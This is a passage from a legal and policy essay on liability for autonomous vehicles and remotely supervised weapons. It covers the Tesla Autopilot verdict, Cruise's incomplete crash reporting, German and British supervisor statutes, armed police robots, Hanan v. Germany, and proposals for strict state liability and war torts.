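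Elish's argument is about how the press and public assign blame, and she says she does not analyse legal liability. A few selected accidents also cannot show how often blame is misplaced. Her idea is most useful for asking whether a particular supervisor could realistically have done what others now say they should have. Vasquez probably could have, but the supervisor in the earlier example, who received two alerts within the same 15 seconds, could not.

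### Dividing the fault: the Tesla verdict

A civil jury can split responsibility between the person and the company, which the Arizona prosecutors did not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

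McGee admitted he had been distracted, and he settled with the victims separately (Fortune, 2025). Tesla blamed him alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025 the jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the victims' lawyers mainly argued that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not adequately check that they were paying attention. The judge had already held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment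 and Daubert Motions* records that Tesla tried to exclude the evidence of one of the victims' experts, Mary Cummings, whose studies of drone supervisors were discussed earlier.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which required a finding about Tesla's state of mind. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, quotes the jury instruction, which defined gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. This is close to the recklessness that criminal courts look for in an individual, but a civil jury could find it in a company and on a lower standard of proof.

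It mattered that the victims were bystanders. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver dies, and Marquette University Law School notes that in most American states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. People killed by a weapon they had no part in operating are bystanders, like Benavides Leon and Angulo, and the supervisor's carelessness would be a poor reason to deny them a claim against the manufacturer.

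In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, so the verdict is not final. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. That objection has some force if nobody had thought of the feature, but much less if a company knows that its customers stop watching and could cheaply detect when they do.

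The contrast with Tempe may be due more to the kind of law involved than to the facts. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided what percentage of the fault was Uber's. A jury could well have assigned more than 33 per cent to Uber, which employed the driver, designed the test and had switched off the backup brakes.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic. It moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

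Cruise had staff who could help its cars remotely, but the software made the second movement by itself within seconds. The case instead concerned what the company's staff learned afterwards and what they disclosed. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event and relied on the officials to notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. Its first written report to the federal road safety regulator did not mention the dragging.

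California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024, the federal regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. That November, Cruise admitted to prosecutors filing a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

The authorities thus punished Cruise chiefly for its reporting, even though a woman had nearly died. The regulator depended on honest reports to learn that cars still on the road might harm someone in the same way. A commander also depends on honest reports when deciding whether to ground a munition after a first wrong strike.

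### Duties written into statute

Vasquez's duties came from her employer's training course. Germany and Britain have written similar duties into law, and both have tried to avoid relying on a person who watches the road for hours.

Germany's road traffic act has allowed cars without a driver in approved areas since July 2021, provided that each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the car's automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor need not watch the journey continuously, but must act when the car sends a signal. If the car is stuck behind a broken-down lorry, for example, and proposes to cross a solid line, the supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it only if it is safe. If the car signals that its automated driving should be switched off, the supervisor must switch it off immediately. The supervisor must also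 respond to the car's reports about its condition, and contact the passengers when the car has stopped itself because of a problem.

The car must be able to manage alone in the meantime. If it reaches the limits of what it can handle or loses its radio link, it must put itself into a "minimal risk condition", which generally means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. The car's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it, must make sure someone performs the supervisor's duties. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. The keeper must also store data when the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near-accidents.

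Germany has separate rules for remote driving, in force since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. Under these rules, a person who steers the car over a video link from a control station counts as its driver and must watch the road throughout.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies even less on human attention. Under section 1, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car like the one in Tempe, which was safe only if Vasquez kept watching, would not qualify. According to Elish, Google's engineers had likewise decided years earlier that they could not reliably hand control back to a person in difficult moments.

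The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits in the car and must take over if the car prompts them to. They are not guilty of offences arising from how the car drove itself, but this protection ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. In the second, nobody in the car has that role, and a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The company behind the software must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

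| Role | What the person must monitor | How fast they must respond | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| German technical supervisor | Signals and requests from the car | Immediately once the car signals, with no fixed number of seconds | The keeper, even without fault; the supervisor if at fault |
| German remote driver | The road, continuously | As fast as a careful driver would | The keeper, even without fault; the remote driver if at fault |
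| British user-in-charge | Demands to take over | Within the time the car's authorisation allows | The insurer pays the victim; the user answers for the driving after that time |
| British licensed operator | Problems during the journey | As its licence and the regulations require | The insurer pays the victim; the regulator can penalise the operator |

None of these laws sets one response time for every situation. "Immediately" in German law means without culpable delay, so a supervisor who is dealing with another car may have an excuse, but the company may not if it gave that supervisor too many cars. These rules would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because much of the harm came from the car pulling over, which is what a minimal risk condition normally calls for.

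### Armed police robots

Most police robots that have carried weapons so far have been remotely controlled by an officer. They are not autonomous, but they raise the question of who may decide to kill from a distance outside armed conflict.

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated it, killing him. This was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

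The rule that police may kill only as a last resort can count both for and against using a robot. The robot let the Dallas police end a threat without sending anyone into Johnson's line of fire. But if officers can stay out of danger, they can often also wait, keep talking or send the robot in with gas instead. The chief's argument is strongest if Johnson could still have shot someone or set off the bombs he claimed to have planted. A court that followed *McCann* would also examine how the police planned the operation, including whether they had considered anything between an assault and a bomb.

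San Francisco debated in advance whether police robots could use deadly force. A California statute that took effect in 2022 requires local police to have a public policy, approved by elected officials, for military-style equipment. A member of the city's legislature proposed a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and wrote that robots could kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. On 29 November 2022 the legislature approved this by eight votes to three, adding that only a few senior officers could authorise it. After protests, the legislature reversed itself a week later and banned deadly force by robots pending further discussion.

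The defeated policy specified who could approve a killing but gave much less detail about who had to call it off if the suspect surrendered while the robot was on its way. That omission would matter a great deal if the robot carried on by itself, whereas the operator of a piloted robot can stop driving.

Later rules have been local and fairly cautious. Los Angeles accepted a donated robot dog in 2023 on the condition that it carried no weapons. North Dakota's older statute bars lethal weapons on police drones but does not bar less lethal ones. The United States has no general federal statute on armed police robots, so a city council's vote can decide whether the city's police may use one.

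### From roads to weapons

Much of this applies to remotely supervised weapons. Like Uber's managers, a commander can reduce a supervisor's workload, check whether supervisors are paying attention and act on what the checks show. Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads resembles a commander's decision to use a munition in a town when engineers have tested it only in the desert. Germany's duty to record near-accidents could be a model for logging vetoed attacks.

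The statutes are harder to apply to weapons because they rely on the car being able to stop. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received remote help between 2 and 4 per cent of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If one person looked after 20 cars and each needed help 3 per cent of the time, that person would be busy for more than half the shift, and many cars would have to wait. A waiting taxi inconveniences its passengers and may block a fire engine, which is a real but limited danger. A munition that has begun its dive cannot wait, so Germany's rule would suit only a munition that breaks off and circles by default.

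Evidence is also easier to obtain in these cases than after a strike abroad, when the attacking army usually controls the records. Civilian investigators obtained Uber's video and logs and tested the car's brakes on the road where the crash happened.

Above all, a car is never supposed to hit anyone, so a designer can program it to brake for any person, and if it does hit someone, everybody knows at once that something has gone wrong. A weapon that stopped for every person would be useless in most attacks, so its supervisor has to judge who the people are as well as whether anyone is there. Vasquez needed only to see that someone was in the road, while the supervisor of the munition has to recognize that the passengers on the bus are not soldiers.

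## Investigation, compensation and liability without fault

The army that carried out a strike abroad usually controls the evidence, so what the families of the people on the bus learn or receive depends largely on what the law requires that army to do.

### When a state must investigate

Humanitarian law requires an investigation mainly when someone may have committed a crime. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial, and the ICRC regards a wider duty to investigate war crimes as customary law. No rule requires an inquiry into every civilian death, since some civilian deaths in war are lawful. The 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy recommend administrative inquiries into violations that are not crimes.

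A duty to investigate only when a crime is suspected works badly for remotely supervised weapons. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the supervisor notices nothing, there is no obvious suspect, and the commander can report an accident without asking who had seen the software's test results. But nobody can rule out a crime without asking that question. A credible report of civilian deaths should therefore be enough to start at least a preliminary inquiry.

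Under human rights law, the duty to investigate arises from the death itself. The European Court of Human Rights requires an investigation that can establish the facts and identify whoever was responsible. It must be prompt, be independent of the people involved, and give the family enough access to protect their interests. Where necessary, it must also cover how the authorities planned and controlled the operation. This is a duty of effort, so an investigation can satisfy it without leading to a prosecution.

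### The air strike near Kunduz

The leading judgment on strikes abroad is the European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank, and the insurgents enlisted villagers to siphon off the fuel. A German officer, Colonel K., watched on infrared video from a base seven kilometres away. An informant repeatedly told K.'s staff that only insurgents were there. American pilots offered to fly low over the crowd to scatter it, but K. refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12 and 8.

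Hanan complained only about the investigation of the strike. International and German law both required Germany to look into a possible war crime, and Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers, so Afghan prosecutors could not act. The Court held that, together, these facts meant Germany owed him an effective investigation. Opening an investigation was not enough by itself to bring the case under the Convention, partly because such a rule might discourage states from opening one. Three judges rejected even the majority's narrower basis for applying the Convention.

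This reasoning may not fully cover a weapon supervised from the attacker's own territory. Germany had troops in Afghanistan under an agreement that shielded them from Afghan courts. If a state sends only munitions, there may be no such agreement, and the state could argue that the local prosecutor is free to investigate. In practice that prosecutor could not question the supervisor or obtain the logs, so a court should give the argument little weight.

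The Court found unanimously that Germany's investigation had been good enough. It criticised K.'s involvement in interviews and visits concerning his own order. His subordinates had also carried out the first inspection on the ground, almost eleven hours after the strike, by which time villagers had removed the bodies. But the authorities had immediately secured the radio recordings and infrared images, which nobody could tamper with, and these supported K.'s account that he had expected no civilians.

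Nobody established how many people died. The German prosecutor estimated about fifty dead and injured, mostly Taliban fighters, while Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* refers to around a hundred civilians. The Court excused the lack of a firm death toll because K.'s guilt depended on what he had believed. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), ECCHR was disappointed by the outcome but welcomed the confirmation that Germany had to investigate to the Convention's standards.

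An inquiry into harm from an autonomous weapon would miss much of what matters if it concentrated on one person's beliefs. The supervisor may have honestly believed the label on the screen, and the fault may lie with an official who received a bad test report months earlier. The Court's standard allows for this because it extends to planning and control.

### Records that show who knew what

Bo and colleagues think digital logs could help investigators trace a violation to particular people, but that opaque and unpredictable software could make this harder. An inquiry would need more than the flight log described earlier.

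| Question for the inquiry | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the supervisor see? | A recording of the actual screen, with its labels and warnings |
| Could the supervisor have stopped the strike? | The times of the alert, the order and the munition's acknowledgement, the state of the link, and any other alerts at that moment |
| Why did the munition choose the bus? | The sensor data, the exact software version, and the search area and target classes loaded before launch |
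| What did the commander know? | Test summaries, earlier vetoes and errors, and a record of who opened each report and when |
| What did the ministry know? | The legal review and its conditions, and any warnings from the manufacturer |

Investigators need accurate clocks to judge whether a supervisor acted in time. In the earlier example, the munition had to receive the order within 15 seconds, and the order arrived after 13. If the clock that recorded its arrival was three seconds fast, the log would show 16 seconds, and investigators would wrongly conclude that the supervisor had been too slow.

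A loitering munition also destroys its memory when it explodes. It therefore has to transmit its records during the flight, and jamming may stop the transmission just when the supervisor loses control. A relay aircraft could store a copy. To expose later tampering, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. This cannot reveal events that the system never recorded. Somebody outside the unit should also hold a copy in case the whole log disappears.

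No treaty sets out such a list. The argument for requiring it under existing law is that a state that must investigate deaths effectively should not field a weapon that makes an effective investigation impossible. No court has yet held this.

### Who has to prove it

Normally, the party that alleges a fact must prove it. The European Court of Human Rights makes an exception when the authorities alone know what happened, for instance when someone dies in custody. The state must then provide a convincing explanation, or the Court may presume that it was responsible.

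The ICJ took a similar approach in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of Congo for its part in the war of 1998 to 2003. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* that Uganda had to show, in the area it had occupied, that a particular injury did not result from its own failures. Elsewhere, Congo had to prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The Court added that the burden may shift to whichever party is better placed to establish a fact.

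That last point would help the victims of a remotely supervised weapon, because the attacker holds the log even though it usually does not occupy the place it hits. An army may reasonably object that publishing the log would teach its enemies how to fool the software, but judges or cleared experts could examine it in private. If the army refuses that too, or says it kept no log, a court has good reason to draw inferences against it.

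The ICJ's flexibility let it award Congo $325 million, against a claim of more than $11 billion, without explaining exactly how it reached the figure. One judge described part of the award as "snatched from thin air". Abraham agrees that the rules are too vague, and argues that they will also leave some losses uncompensated.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution keeps the burden of proof, so a missing log usually helps the accused. The same missing log can therefore lead to the state losing its case and the commander being acquitted. This is a good reason not to let the commander's unit control the only copy of the log.

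### What the state owes, and why families seldom receive it

A state responsible for an unlawful strike must stop any continuing breach and, if the circumstances require, offer guarantees that the violation will not happen again. It must also make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation and acknowledging the wrong. If faulty software led to a strike on a bus, for example, the state might withdraw and retest the software, pay the victims' families and tell them what happened.

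The obligation to compensate is normally owed to another state. Reisman (2013) calls this system "depersonalized" and contrasts it with human rights law, under which the injured person can claim. Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, points out that the victims' government may have political reasons not to claim, may sign away its citizens' claims in a peace treaty, or may spend the money on general reconstruction. Criminal courts rarely compensate victims either. By the end of 2022, the ICC had ordered individual compensatory payments in only one case, and the convicted man could not afford them.

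When families themselves sue in their own country's courts, the attacking state can usually claim immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, after Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany for Nazi massacres and forced labour. It held that Germany was immune despite the gravity of the crimes, and even though German forces had committed some of them on Italian soil.

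In the attacker's courts, an exclusion for combat often blocks claims. The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the warship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. American law bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. The same protection would probably cover the maker of a munition, so the families of the people on the bus may be unable to rely on product liability, which helped the victims of Tesla's Autopilot.

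Relatives of the Kunduz victims also lost in Germany, where the highest civil court held in 2016 that the ordinary rules on compensation for official misconduct do not apply to military operations abroad. In *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), Abraham argues that neither legal doctrine nor theory requires such exclusions, and that the policy reasons for them are inadequate.

Secrecy makes all these claims harder to prove. The prosecutor gave Hanan's lawyer access to the investigation file only after closing the case, and then only to the unclassified parts. Without seeing how the weapon classified the bus, a claimant can hardly prove that the army should have expected the error.

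The payments families receive are often voluntary. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed at Kunduz and to each of 11 people injured. The United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 by paying the victims' families $61.8 million, or roughly $250,000 for each Iranian who died, without admitting fault. Smart (2010), in *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*, examines the limits of compensation for civilian victims under international law and in American practice, and asks whether states could extend it. Voluntary payments can arrive much faster than a judgment, but a government can also decide to pay nothing, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it had $3 million available for such payments.

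### Crootof's war torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed the best-known alternative in her 2016 article *War Torts*. A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly running someone over, for which the victim can claim damages. A war torts regime would make states pay for serious violations of humanitarian law, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposed strict liability, under which the state pays even if it took all reasonable care. The state could reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

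Crootof compares the problem to the Industrial Revolution, when machines began injuring large numbers of strangers whom nobody had meant to hurt, and courts developed much of modern tort law in response. Domestic law already imposes strict liability for some activities, such as blasting, partly because they remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out and partly because victims often cannot prove what went wrong. Crootof thinks both reasons apply to autonomous weapons. She would make the state pay rather than the soldier, because the state chooses and tests the weapons and can afford to compensate victims.

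Her precedents show that states will sometimes pay without accepting blame. Besides Flight 655, she cites the American Foreign Claims Act of 1942 and NATO's agreement on the status of visiting forces, which lets civilians claim for damage done by allied troops. In 1998 an American military jet on a training flight cut the cable of a ski lift in Italy and killed twenty people. A US court-martial acquitted the pilot of manslaughter, but the families received nearly $2 million for each victim, and the United States paid most of this under the NATO agreement. The accident happened in peacetime in an allied country, though, so it is a much easier case than a strike on an enemy town.

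Crootof has since widened the proposal. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she argued that states should pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war, whatever the weapon. Claims could go to a court, an administrative fund that pays without a trial, or a mixture of the two. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she prefers a permanent body to institutions created for a single conflict, which help only victims with political support.

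### Geiß and the law of space

The German international lawyer Robin Geiß, who later became director of the UN's disarmament research institute, argued for strict state liability at the Geneva talks in 2016. He reasoned that states would be introducing weapons whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and that victims would struggle to prove that any particular person was at fault. He thought the state that gains from the weapon should carry that risk. But he recognised that war differs from peacetime industry because armies may lawfully cause some damage, so he suggested a graduated system with strict liability only for certain kinds of harm.

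His main precedent was the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which about a hundred states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. A state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but the claimant must prove fault if the damage is to another state's spacecraft. People on the ground, unlike another space agency, never chose to take part in space travel. By the same logic, a state might be strictly liable for hitting a bus but not an enemy tank.

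The convention has had one real test. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it had to bargain for the money. Under the convention, a claims commission's decision binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound.

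The analogy with satellites is limited. Only a few states launched satellites in 1972, damage on the ground was very rare, and satellites, unlike weapons, are not meant to hit anyone. A satellite's origin is usually known, whereas both sides in a war may use the same munition. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim's family must still prove whose weapon caused the harm.

### A malfunction nobody could have foreseen

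In a hypothetical case, an army has done everything right. Its munition has completed 30,000 test runs without an error, the search area is small and the supervisor is alert. Then two signals arrive in the same millisecond and trigger a software fault that no engineer had foreseen. The screen keeps showing a real troop carrier while the munition dives at a bus and kills twelve people. The table compares this case with a lawful strike on a real troop carrier that also kills a passing cyclist.

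| Rule | The bus | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Nobody is guilty | Nobody is guilty |
| Current law on state responsibility | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Crootof's 2016 proposal | The state pays if a blameless error can be a serious violation | The state pays nothing |
| Crootof's 2022 proposal | The state pays | The state pays |
| Strict liability for errors only | The state pays | The state pays nothing |

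The 2016 proposal removes the need to prove fault but still requires a serious violation of humanitarian law, which may leave some victims without compensation. If Pacholska is right that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule on distinction, the strike on the bus may not be a violation. Crootof, however, assumes that a weapon's behaviour can amount to a violation even if no person acted wilfully. To be sure of covering such strikes, a treaty would have to base liability on the harm itself, as the space convention does.

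The malfunction was also more foreseeable than it sounds. By the earlier arithmetic, 30,000 clean runs still allow an error rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one error in 5,000 engagements. Nobody could have predicted this fault or this bus, but the army, unlike the passengers, could have predicted that some such loss was quite possible and set money aside for it. This is the best argument for strict liability, and it does not depend on the army having been careless.

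Strict liability might also affect how often an army uses a weapon. Under a fault rule, an army that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many missions it flies. In the earlier example of the small search area, each mission carried an expected 0.02 wrong strikes. If each wrong strike kills twelve people, the expected toll is 0.24 deaths per mission. At the rate Germany paid for Kunduz, the expected compensation would be $1,200 per mission, which few commanders would notice. At the rate paid for Flight 655, it would be about $60,000, perhaps as much as the munition costs. The effect on behaviour therefore depends heavily on the size of the payments and on whether they come out of the military's own budget.

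### Would states agree?

One objection is that states have little reason to accept such a regime. *War Torts* (2016) acknowledges that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. States with the most advanced weapons would expect to pay more than they received.

Crootof replies that they may face something worse, because after a terrible accident the public will demand that someone answer for it, and courts may stretch criminal law to find a culprit. She also suggests that governments resist moral blame more than they resist paying. The settlement over Flight 655 supports this. Her first claim is doubtful, because after several of the mistaken strikes described earlier, nobody faced trial and the law did not change.

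States have supported broad compensation when another state has to pay. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for all direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait, including losses caused by the forces that drove it out. A UN commission paid about $52 billion, and claimants did not have to show that a particular strike had been unlawful. In December 2025, more than thirty states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine. Both schemes make the invader pay because its invasion was illegal, so neither requires a defending army to pay for its own mistakes.

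A state could instead act alone. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations, lawful or not. Their model is an American programme from the Second World War that still covers civilian contractors injured by the hazards of war. Congress could pass such a scheme without Russia's consent. Compensation would not require a finding of guilt, but a later Congress could repeal the scheme.

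### Does payment license harm?

Another worry is that putting a price on harm makes it acceptable. In an experiment published in 2000, day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee. A commander who knows that the ministry will pay compensation if a weapon hits a bus might likewise take less care to prevent this.

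Commanders now have little financial reason to take care, because civilian deaths usually cost their forces nothing. A war torts regime would require payment, but it would not replace the other rules. A reckless commander could still go to prison, and the state would still have to stop an unlawful practice. The risk that payment displaces these rules is greatest if governments offer money in exchange for ending an inquiry, so a sensible scheme would pay the victim's family without closing the investigation.

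Liability could also affect the other side's behaviour. In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects such a rule to upset the balance of interests in the law of war. For example, a defender might have less reason to move civilians away from its troops if the attacker had to pay for every civilian death.

### Keeping lawful and unlawful harm apart

Abraham raises the most serious objection to Crootof's later proposal. If an attacker must pay for civilian deaths that humanitarian law permits, just as it must for unlawful ones, the law seems to both permit the harm and treat it as a wrong. Crootof compares war to keeping a dog, which is lawful even though the owner must pay if it bites. Abraham answers that the owner is liable for the bite, which was never permitted, whereas the law of war openly permits acts that would be wrongs in peacetime. Abraham would require reparation only for losses caused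 by violations of the laws of war.

Crootof could reply that a duty to pay need not imply wrongdoing. A government that lawfully takes someone's land for a railway must still pay for it. An administrative fund would make this clearer than a court that declares the state liable. Abraham accepts that a no-fault fund alongside a fault-based court would ease some of these concerns.

The objection is much weaker against strict liability that covers only errors. Because the army never meant to hit the bus and gained no military advantage from it, paying compensation does not cast doubt on lawful attacks. The cyclist's family would still receive nothing. That is hard to defend to them, but it leaves the existing law intact.

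Under the narrower rule, if a gunner makes the same honest mistake and kills the passengers of another bus, their families get nothing, because no autonomous weapon was involved. An army might then choose gunners over a munition that makes fewer mistakes, to avoid paying. A state could prevent this by paying compensation for every mistaken strike on civilians, whatever weapon was used. That would cost more, but families would no longer have to prove what kind of weapon killed their relatives.
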